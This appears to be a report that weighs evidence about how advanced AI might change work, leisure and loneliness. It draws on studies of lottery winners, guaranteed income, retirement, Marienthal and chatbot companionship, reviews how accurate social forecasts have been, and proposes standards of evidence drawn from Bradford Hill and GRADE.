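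The essay's strongest argument is that people who already read will read more when they have time, while people who don't read will not start. But most people in studies of this had jobs or were in school, and a free evening after work is different from a free decade. Lederman's most encouraging example has the same weakness. Chess is more popular than ever, more than 20 years after a computer beat the world champion, so people can enjoy an activity that machines do better. But most chess players also have a job or go to school, and chess has not had to replace either. Studies of people who do not need to work come closer to testing whether a pastime can replace work or school.

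## Looking for evidence closer to the forecast

Some people already live with part of what forecasters expect advanced AI to bring. Lottery winners have money they did not work for, retired people have years of free time, and many people confide in chatbots. When someone cites a trend in phone use as evidence about life after AGI, a reader can ask whether studies of these people would be a better guide.

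Suppose the forecast is that machines will do nearly all the necessary work and governments will share out the gains. People would then have a secure income and as much free time as they like. They would lose no status by not having a job, and everyone they know would be in the same position. Each of the groups below has some of these four features, but none has them all.

### Money, but most people keep working

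Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared players who had the same chance of each prize but won different amounts, so the amount each received was random, as in a randomised trial. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so winners had little reason to exaggerate how well things had turned out.

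An extra $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The estimates for happiness (0.016 SD) and mental health (0.013 SD) were too small to distinguish from zero.

Winners could use their extra income to stop working, but most cut back only modestly, and many won too little to do more. By Lindqvist and colleagues' conversion, $100,000 pays about $6,000 a year for 20 years. The players had been earning about $35,000 a year on average, so replacing that for 20 years would take roughly $580,000, and only 95 of them won more than $600,000. They were also about 60 years old on average when they answered the survey. The study is good evidence that unearned money doesn't make people miserable, but much weaker evidence about life without work, because winners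 who stay in their jobs keep their colleagues and status, and their friends still go to work too.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied younger and poorer people. Two American charities gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people aged 21 to 40, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. The larger payment added about 40% to the average household's income. It reduced the share of people in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points and cut working time by one to two hours a week. People used the extra time mainly for leisure. They did not spend more time on childcare, exercise or improving themselves, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases. Well-being was higher in the first year and then fell back to the level of the control group.

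The trial was too small to show whether the Swedish result holds in America, so it doesn't establish that the pleasure of free money wears off. The two payments differed by about $34,000 over three years. At the Swedish rate, that would raise life satisfaction by 0.34 × 0.037, or about 0.013 SD, while a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of around 0.1 SD or more. Money might do more for poor people than for Swedish winners, and the first-year gain is consistent with that. The recipients also knew that the payments would end.

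People also disagree about whether such payments reduce work at all. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) found that employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average across 30 randomised American pilots. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for such payments, concludes that cash strengthens employment. This dispute hardly matters for a forecast about life after work, because on either account nearly everyone who would have worked without the money worked with it. The pilots partly match the forecast on income, since they gave people money, but few people could live on $1,000 a month. They don't match it on free time or status, and most of the recipients' neighbours received nothing.

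### Free time, with and without money

Retirement comes closer to the forecast because retired people usually have a pension and a great deal of free time, and few people think less of them for not working. Healthy people retire at different ages from sick ones, so a simple comparison of retired and working people would mislead. Economists avoid this problem by studying the ages at which people qualify for a pension, when many stop work for reasons unrelated to their health.

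The results are mixed but mostly reassuring. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov used American pension rules in this way and found that retirement improved both health and life satisfaction. But Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when they can first claim Social Security pensions. Both findings could be true if retirement suits most people and is dangerous for a few. Like Cowen's comparison with retirement, these results provide little evidence about people who never start a career.

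Bleak evidence about free time comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed at the end of the 1920s. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when most families were living on unemployment relief or had exhausted it. The villagers had far more time than before and did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had dropped its borrowing fee. Men walked slowly down the main street, stopped often, and struggled to say how they had spent the day. The team classed more than two thirds of families as "resigned", meaning they kept the household going but no longer planned or hoped for much.

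In Marienthal, unlike in the other studies, nearly a whole community lost its work together, as in the forecast. This makes it the best support for the argument in *What Will We Do?* that free time doesn't create purpose. But the villagers were also very poor, and the families that coped best had more money. Those the team called "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month per adult, while the "apathetic" ones had 19. The study also had no comparison village, and Austria was in a depression, so some of the gloom might have appeared even if the factory had stayed open.

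### Why the results differ

The events in these studies change different things. Lottery winners gain money, and most keep working. Retirees lose their work but keep a pension and a respected position. The closure at Marienthal took away work, money and status together, so nobody can tell from that study alone which loss did the most damage.

A German study helps to separate them. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed people who were unemployed until they retired. When these people retire, their free time doesn't change and their income may not change much, but they are now pensioners rather than unemployed. Their life satisfaction rises noticeably, while that of people who retire straight from a job changes little. So a good part of the misery of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect.

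If so, the misery should shrink when fewer people are expected to work. Andrew Clark found some support for this in British surveys, where unemployed people reported better mental well-being if more of those around them were also unemployed. That favours a hopeful view of life after advanced AI. Marienthal is not a clear counterexample, because its villagers still believed that a man ought to support his family, and they could not.

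The evidence suggests that free time does most people little harm if they have enough money and a respectable reason for not working. The evidence is weakest on children, because nobody in these studies grew up expecting never to need a job.

### A month with a chatbot

Other researchers have studied people who already use AI a lot. The best known of their trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice).

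In the first version of the paper, people who spoke with the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, once the researchers adjusted for how long each person used it. This adjustment is risky because the version people were given affected how long they used it. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed averaged 4.4. Comparing only people with equal usage times partly undoes the random assignment. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

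The finding that held up is a correlation. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after adjustment for how they had started. Heavy use may have caused this, but people whose month was going badly may also have turned to the chatbot more, so the correlation does not prove that chatbots cause loneliness. Since every participant used ChatGPT, the trial also cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

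In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, in measured steps so that it acted warmer and more eager for friendship, or colder and more formal. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

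At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but after 20 conversations the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people assigned to a friendly version were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future, both by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which is also how some addictions develop. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one.

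The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, with an estimate of 0.00 SD and an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. So the trial supports a claim about attachment, but not the claim that friendly chatbots make people depressed, at least within a month.

The trial also bears on the argument that people would become more attached to a more capable AI. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment and the friendliest put people off, so a company could not increase attachment indefinitely by making its AI friendlier. But an AI that understood each user well might find the level of friendliness that produces the most attachment in that person, which no single version in the trial could do for everyone.

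### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Early experiments were encouraging. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a short chat with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily chats. Longer studies have mostly failed to find a lasting benefit, though they use different chatbots and comparison groups, so they are not exact replications.

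UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Some texted a supportive chatbot every day, some texted a randomly chosen student, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano compared three weeks of companion use with three weeks of word games and found that companion use had no significant effect on people's social lives.

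*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion did better than those without it. It also notes that the students in the UBC trial who texted each other had briefly met in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Meeting in person is an advantage for the human partner, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal.

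The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. The researchers asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those who talked to the AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and saw less of their friends and family.

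This trial is the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI companionship is good for people, because the control group was not asked to do anything. But that is also its main weakness, because the treatment was a daily conversation about one's own feelings and worries, and the researchers had warned in their analysis plan that this might lead people to brood. Someone who wrote about her troubles in a diary every day might have felt worse too. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics with the AI ended up 0.06 SD worse off than people who discussed politics with it, which hints at the same effect. However, brooding by itself would not obviously explain why people ate more dinners alone. A trial with a third group that kept a daily diary could separate the effects of AI companionship from those of brooding.

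The French sample had 8,000 people, enough that the researchers expected to detect differences as small as 0.06 SD. The harm could therefore be well established but small.

Studies that follow real users for longer are less reliable about cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with their chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Use that was one standard deviation (SD) more intense went with 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each SD less of that time went with about 0.14 SD lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a small link between use and well-being through time with others, about 0.02 SD. The later use, time with others and well-being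 were also measured in the same survey, so the study cannot show which changed first.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial, surveyed more than 2,000 adults every three months for a year, according to 404 Media. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier. This fits the therapist's phrase "symptom and accelerant", but another change during the year, such as a divorce, could have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

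### Skill and persistence

Trials of AI's effects on learning have given clearer results than trials of its effects on loneliness, partly because test scores are easier to measure than moods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance* reports a set of trials with 1,222 people, in which about ten minutes of AI help made people perform worse and give up more often once the help was gone. Anthropic ran a trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

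The tool's design seems to matter a great deal. A second version of the mathematics tutor, which gave hints and held back answers, largely avoided the damage. In another trial covered by the same review, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 SD on most measures.

Some of the widely quoted evidence is weaker. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after losing it, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles hard. Another study found that the rate at which experienced doctors detected bowel growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that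 affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not clearly decline.

These results may be of limited use for forecasting, because all the trials test people after taking the AI away, and that might seldom happen once AI is advanced. A pupil who can't do algebra unaided may never need to. The finding about giving up is more relevant, because learning the violin or a language for pleasure takes persistence too, even if nobody has to do it for a living. But no trial has shown that people who give up sooner on a mathematics problem also give up sooner on the violin.

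### Entry-level jobs

AI may also be reducing the number of jobs for young people. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

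Other economists doubted that AI was the cause. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and firms that want to shrink often start by not replacing junior staff. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for problems that affect a whole firm, but this doesn't fully account for firms that cut their youngest staff first. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast, and Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a loss confined to young workers in a few occupations might not show up in an average over all workers.

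If AI is the cause, the decline is more relevant than the trend in teenagers' career plans, which began before ChatGPT. But the decline is still evidence about a transition in which young people need jobs and cannot find them. That resembles Marienthal more than a society where machines support everyone.

### Ranking the evidence

The table starts with the evidence most like life after advanced AI. The strongest experiments tend to be near the bottom, because researchers can randomly assign people to receive a payment or have a month of conversations, but can't randomly assign them to live without work.

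| Evidence | Likeness to the forecast | Strength of causal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement studies | Fairly high: income, free time and status, but only after a career | Moderate: pension ages provide natural experiments |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fairly high for companionship: real users over a year | Weak: correlations, with many people lost |
| Marienthal | Medium: free time and a whole village affected, but severe poverty | Weak to moderate: no comparison village |
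| Fréget and colleagues | Medium: daily use of ordinary AI tools, for a month | Strong for the daily task, weaker for AI as the reason |
| Entry-level hiring | Medium: AI may be affecting a whole labour market, but people still need jobs | Weak to moderate: several rival causes |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | Fairly low: lasting money, but most winners kept working | Strong |
| Kirk and colleagues | Fairly low: short daily chats with a weak model | Strong for friendly against cold chatbots |
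| Fang and colleagues | Fairly low: about five minutes a day | Strong for comparing versions, weak for heavy use |
| Trials of AI help and skill | Low: single tasks, with the AI then removed | Strong for short-term effects |
| Vivalt and colleagues | Low: a temporary payment too small to live on | Strong |
| Trials of cutting social media | Low: a different product, given up for a few weeks | Moderate: people know which group they are in |

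## How well forecasts of social change have done

Whatever the evidence, a writer still has to turn it into a forecast. Researchers have scored some of the forecasts experts have made about social change. The forecasts' accuracy varies a great deal with the subject and with how far ahead the experts looked.

### Social scientists in the pandemic

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, psychologists predicted in the media how it would change people's lives. They often spoke about matters outside their own field, according to PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023). The psychologist Igor Grossmann and a large group of colleagues ran two tournaments to test how good social scientists' forecasts are.

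*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports that 86 teams made 359 forecasts in May 2020. Each forecast gave monthly values over the next year for one of 12 American measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation or racial bias. The teams could see more than three years of past data. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams made 546 forecasts for the following six months.

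The teams competed against three simple statistical rules. One used the average of past values, one started from recent values and added random changes of a size seen before, and one extended the past trend in a straight line. In the first tournament, the social scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures, which concerned stereotypes about women and careers. In the second, they did so on five. The social scientists were also no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, although they did better on a few measures, most clearly life satisfaction.

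Beating all three rules is a strict test, since nobody knew in advance which would do best. The scientists beat the average of the three on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. The pandemic also made forecasting unusually hard. Many measures jumped in its first months and then moved back toward normal, so teams that started from the latest figures were less accurate in the first half of the year than in the second. Repeating the tournaments in a calmer period would show how much of the poor result was due to the pandemic.

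About half the teams used no statistical model of past data and relied on theory or intuition. In the first tournament, these teams forecast no better than the public, while teams that used past data beat the public. Simple models beat complicated ones. Teams did somewhat better if a member had published research on the subject or had competed in a forecasting tournament before, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. These differences were small, and only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second.

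New information helped more. Among teams that entered both tournaments, forecasts made in the autumn had about a fifth less error than those made in May for the same six months. Teams that joined only in the autumn did just as well as those revising an earlier forecast.

*When expert predictions fail* (2024) suggests that knowing a subject helped so little because theories in social science tend to leave out important causes, mix up effects on individuals with effects on societies, and give little indication of how large an effect should be. For example, a psychologist may be right that isolation makes people unhappy but have no idea how far a country's average happiness will fall.

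Researchers have begun to give AI systems similar problems. *SocietyBench* (2026) tests how well six leading language models and three AI agent systems forecast the course of real social events and the public's reaction to them. But it covers only particular events, so a high score would be weak evidence that AI can foresee a slow change in how people live.

### Keynes's 15-hour week

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes forecast income and working hours a century ahead. One forecast has proved much more accurate than the other.

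Keynes expected living standards in the most advanced countries to be four to eight times as high in 100 years, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. This required growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Neither condition held, but income per person has still grown more than fourfold in Britain and more than fivefold in the United States. He had extended a trend and given a range wide enough for the forecast to hold despite a world war.

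For working hours, Keynes suggested "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". To get from his forecast of wealth to this one, he had to assume what people would do with their wealth. If average income is five times what it was in 1930 and people work 31 hours a week, about what Cowen says Germans work, they could earn the average income of 1930 in about six hours a week (31 ÷ 5). Keynes was right that people would be able to work much less, but most of them chose more goods and services instead, or had jobs that did not let them choose.

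One reason working hours have fallen less than Keynes forecast in 1930 is that a rise in hourly pay has two opposing effects. People can afford more time off, but they also give up more income for each hour they don't work. People also want things that did not exist in 1930, and they compare themselves with their neighbours. Keynes thought the desire to be better off than others might have no limit, but he still expected people to satisfy their basic needs and then turn to other things. His calculation also used averages, and a worker whose pay has grown more slowly than average has less reason to cut her hours.

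Keynes also failed to foresee that people would take much of their extra leisure at the beginning and end of life. As a rough illustration, suppose a man in 1930 worked 45 hours a week from age 15 to 65 and died at 68. Averaged over all the years from 15 to his death, that is about 42 hours a week (45 × 50 ÷ 53). Suppose a man today works 31 hours a week from 21 to 64 and dies at 83. His average from age 15 is about 20 hours (31 × 43 ÷ 68), so by this measure Keynes was much less wrong than he seems.

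His forecast was still wrong, because it was about the working week. The illustration also leaves out women, who do far more paid work now than they did in 1930. But it explains how two writers can cite the same history and disagree about whether leisure has grown. Someone who predicts that AI will give people more free time should say whether they mean shorter weeks, longer education or earlier retirement, because these would lead to quite different societies.

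### Ten years and more

Keynes is a single case, and people can find a famous success or failure to support almost any view of forecasting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from them.

Some old forecasts are easy to check. A 1972 forecast was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is impossible to score, because it includes no standard for "reliable". Many claims about AI have the same problem. Sherwin's prediction about relationships, sex and birth rates has no date or amount, and only the part about births has an obvious official statistic to check it against.

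Even precise forecasts are often hard to learn from. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether a wrong forecast was overconfident or one the forecaster thought unlikely to come true. There is usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, which matters because some predictions, such as that the world's population will grow, are easy to get right. Muehlhauser also found that the most prominent forecasting studies never checked their own results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

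In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have since scored one small set of very long forecasts, which Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists, how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether borders would change.

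They scored each answer as (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the person gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also did better than a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. As the horizon lengthened, accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

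These results show that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but they don't support much confidence about forecasts of social change. Tetlock studied very few subjects, and he chose ones that change slowly so that forecasters would have a chance. A sceptic can add that the period was fairly calm. Tetlock and colleagues make a related point about nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% among the others. The specialists scored better because it did not happen, and would have scored worse if it had. People who think disasters are unlikely score well in a calm period, whether or not they have good reasons.

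People also seem to find it easier to foresee that a trend will continue than that it will change direction. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* looked back at predictions that drug experts in Finland made between 2009 and 2011. The experts correctly expected drug use to keep increasing but had more trouble predicting changes in which drugs were popular. They also expected ordinary doctors to take on more addiction care, but it became more specialised.

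### What panels say about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included experts in the subjects and "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that were settled first.

The superforecasters and the experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI also did better than most of them expected on three standard tests of language models. These four misses probably have one main cause, the unexpectedly fast progress of language models, so they are weaker evidence of poor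 judgement than four unrelated mistakes would be.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. So a reader cannot correct such forecasts by assuming that technology always moves faster than experts think.

Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Forecasters who did well on the early questions did not share any particular view of long-term risks, so their success gives little guidance about whose view of the distant future to trust.

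Few of these questions concern daily life. One, which will be settled in 2030, is what share of people in OECD countries will be in the labour force, which bears on whether AI will replace paid work. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Until such questions are settled, the panels' record mainly covers what machines can do, and we can learn little from it about how people will respond.

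Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander describes a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. Their median answer was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later. Many of the researchers had probably never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot.

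The survey was repeated in 2022. About three months later ChatGPT came out and met five of its milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander, writing about a year after that, thought the 2016 answers had been remarkably accurate, but they look worse now. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and AI systems were doing so by 2026. Near-term questions are usually scored first, so a forecaster's record can look good for years before anyone can score the harder ones.

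Question wording also caused a problem in a later panel of AI experts. The experts estimated what share of the panel would agree, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario of AI progress matched events best. The average estimate was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert could have answered 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

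*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the long-range answers in one tournament were closer to opinion poll responses than to forecasts. That description is fair when people have no way to learn from their mistakes, and it also fits the Elon University survey of experts on AI.

### Does a poor record favour no change?

A writer who predicts great changes from AI might reply that if experts cannot forecast society, that counts equally against anyone who predicts that life will go on much as before.

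This objection is correct about confident forecasts of stability. Over the 25 years after 1997, 9 of the 40 borders or countries in Tetlock's study changed. Under his scoring rule, in which lower scores are better, a person who gave every change a probability of zero would have scored 9 ÷ 40, or 0.225. A person who knew that some would change but not which, and gave each change a probability of 22.5%, would have scored 0.225 × 0.775, or about 0.174.

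The success of simple rules in the tournaments is consistent with this. A rule that predicts no change can have the smallest average error because real changes go in both directions, and a guess in the middle limits how far off the forecast can be. The rule can give the best single guess and still be wrong nearly every time. The record therefore supports starting from the present trend or the latest figure and putting a wide range around it.

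But the objection doesn't make a dramatic forecast any more likely. A wide range for loneliness in 2046 includes a steep rise, a steep fall and everything in between. Anyone who predicts the steep rise still needs a reason to prefer it, such as a cause that has passed the earlier checks.

The range should also widen with time. If a measure drifts at random, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of years. A figure that typically moves 2 percentage points in a year would move about 4.5 in five years and 9 in twenty. Real trends can move much faster. For example, the share of students who count as uncertain about their careers rose 14 points in four years.

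### How much to discount a confident forecast

Suppose a writer is 90% sure that a social change will happen within a stated time, but only 20% of comparable changes happened within the same length of time. Someone judging the claim can take a weighted average of the two figures. No study has measured the right weights, so the weights in this table are a rough judgement based on the record above.

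| Horizon | Weight on the writer's forecast | Weight on the base rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Five years | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| Twenty years | 10% | 90% | 27% |

The evidence on one-year forecasts comes mainly from the Grossmann tournaments. Half is about right for a writer who starts from past data and knows the subject, but too high for one who relies on theory alone. The writer's confidence should not change this figure, since the teams' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

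There is less evidence on forecasts made five years ahead, and most of it comes from politics and technology. Readers should give more weight to the median of many independent forecasts than to one writer's forecast, and more weight to forecasters who have made precise predictions before and published how they turned out than to those who have not.

The nearest evidence on twenty-year forecasts is Tetlock's small study of borders and nuclear weapons. His nuclear specialists deserved much more than a tenth of the weight because they could tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Nobody has shown similar skill in forecasting loneliness, mental health or how people spend their free time that far ahead.

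If advanced AI arrives within those twenty years, the base rate also becomes doubtful, because it comes from societies without such AI. Someone judging the claim then has good reason to widen the range in both directions, but no record from which to calculate how much.

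## Standards of evidence, applied to two claims

Discounting confident claims because forecasters have a poor record treats all such claims alike, so readers also need a way to tell careful claims from careless ones. This report proposes the eight standards below, but nobody has tested whether claims that meet them come true more often.

1. Name the outcome, the people affected, the date and the size of the change. Without these, nobody can check the claim.

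2. Show that the measure is stable. As the OECD's two rates of career uncertainty for 2022 show, a figure can depend heavily on how researchers treat the answers.

3. Offer two independent kinds of evidence about the cause. People in a trial know what they have given up, and people in a survey have chosen their own habits. If trials and surveys agree, neither weakness can easily explain both results. Two surveys with the same weakness count as one kind.

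4. List the comparison cases in advance. A list that a writer draws up afterwards tends to contain the cases that suit her.

5. State what would differ under advanced AI. The writer should say which conditions the cause depends on, such as a need for paid work or companies that live on advertising, and why she expects them to last.

6. Name the rival explanations, and say what each one predicts that the favoured explanation does not. Otherwise nobody can tell which of them the evidence supports.

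7. Give a prediction that someone can check within three years. By the time anyone can score a forecast for 2046, the score will be little use. A correct short-term prediction does not prove the long-term one, but a wrong one exposes a mistaken theory early. Three years also gives yearly surveys time to pick up a change.

8. Match the wording to the weakest step. A conclusion that depends on three near-certainties and a guess is a guess.

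These rules are meant for deciding how confidently to state a claim. A writer with only one kind of evidence can still publish the claim, as long as she writes "may" and not "will". Using the rules to decide whether to act could favour complacency, because two kinds of evidence take years to collect and a new technology may do its harm first.

### How older rules compare

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had a similar problem with smoke and industrial chemicals, which nobody could ethically test on people. In *The Environment and Disease*, he suggested examining a link between an exposure and a disease from nine viewpoints. The first four are how strong the link is, whether different studies find it, whether the exposure goes with one particular disease, and whether the exposure came first. The other five are whether more exposure brings more disease, whether the mechanism is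 plausible, whether the link fits other knowledge, whether experiments support it, and whether similar cases exist. Hill did not intend these as a scoring system. Thomley's teaching slides, *Bradford Hill Criteria*, quote his warning that "no formal tests of significance can answer those questions".

Hill's viewpoints are most useful for checking a proposed cause. One is that a cause must come before its effect, so ChatGPT cannot have caused a rise in career uncertainty that preceded it. Another is the strength of the association, because a confounder can more easily produce a weak association than a strong one. Smokers in Hill's day died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, while heavy social media use among British 14-year-olds is associated with about twice the rate of depression.

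Foreshadowing claims rely heavily on analogy, which Hill listed last. One of his examples was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He thought doctors should therefore accept weaker evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy. But they would still need some evidence about the new drug. Similarly, the history of social media is a reason to take early trials of AI companions seriously, but it cannot replace those trials.

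Hill was asking about people who had already been exposed, so his viewpoints don't cover whether a cause will have the same effect in a different society. GRADE, a system medical reviewers use, comes closer. It rates how certain a body of evidence is on four levels, from high to very low. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues start randomised trials at high certainty and other studies of treatments at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws such as indirectness, which means that the studies differ from the question at hand in their people, treatment, comparison or outcome. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) explain that reviewers should ask how likely each large difference is to change the size of the effect substantially. The more likely that is, the stronger the case for a lower rating.

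Medical reviewers lower their ratings of evidence over differences far smaller than the arrival of advanced AI. *Interventions for quitting vaping* lowered its rating of one finding by two levels because the studies had all tested the same text-message programme on fairly similar people. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, a review of ways to help people stop taking sedatives, expected to treat evidence on non-drug methods as indirect if it came mainly from trials before 2000, partly because leaflets sent by post may work less well in the digital age. If the internet can make a trial of leaflets out of date, AI that does most human work could also make a trial of quitting Facebook out of date.

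Suppose a reviewer used GRADE to rate the trials of cutting social media as evidence about the effects of AI companions. The evidence would start at high certainty. The reviewer might lower it one level because participants knew which group they were in, and two more for indirectness, since the trials studied mostly young adults giving up a different product for a few weeks. The rating would then be very low, which under GRADE means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. It could be larger or smaller.

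GRADE also ties wording to certainty, and the eighth standard comes from this practice. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the wording for each level. Reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. At the lowest level, they write only that the effects are "very uncertain". A magazine article about AI could use the same four phrases.

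Registered reports address a different weakness, that researchers can change their analysis after seeing the results. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before collecting the data, and the journal agrees at that point to publish whatever they find. A writer on AI can get some of the same protection by listing comparison cases in advance and committing to a prediction. The protection is weaker because she has usually noticed the trend before she starts, so she can register only what she expects to happen next.

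### Phone use and AI products

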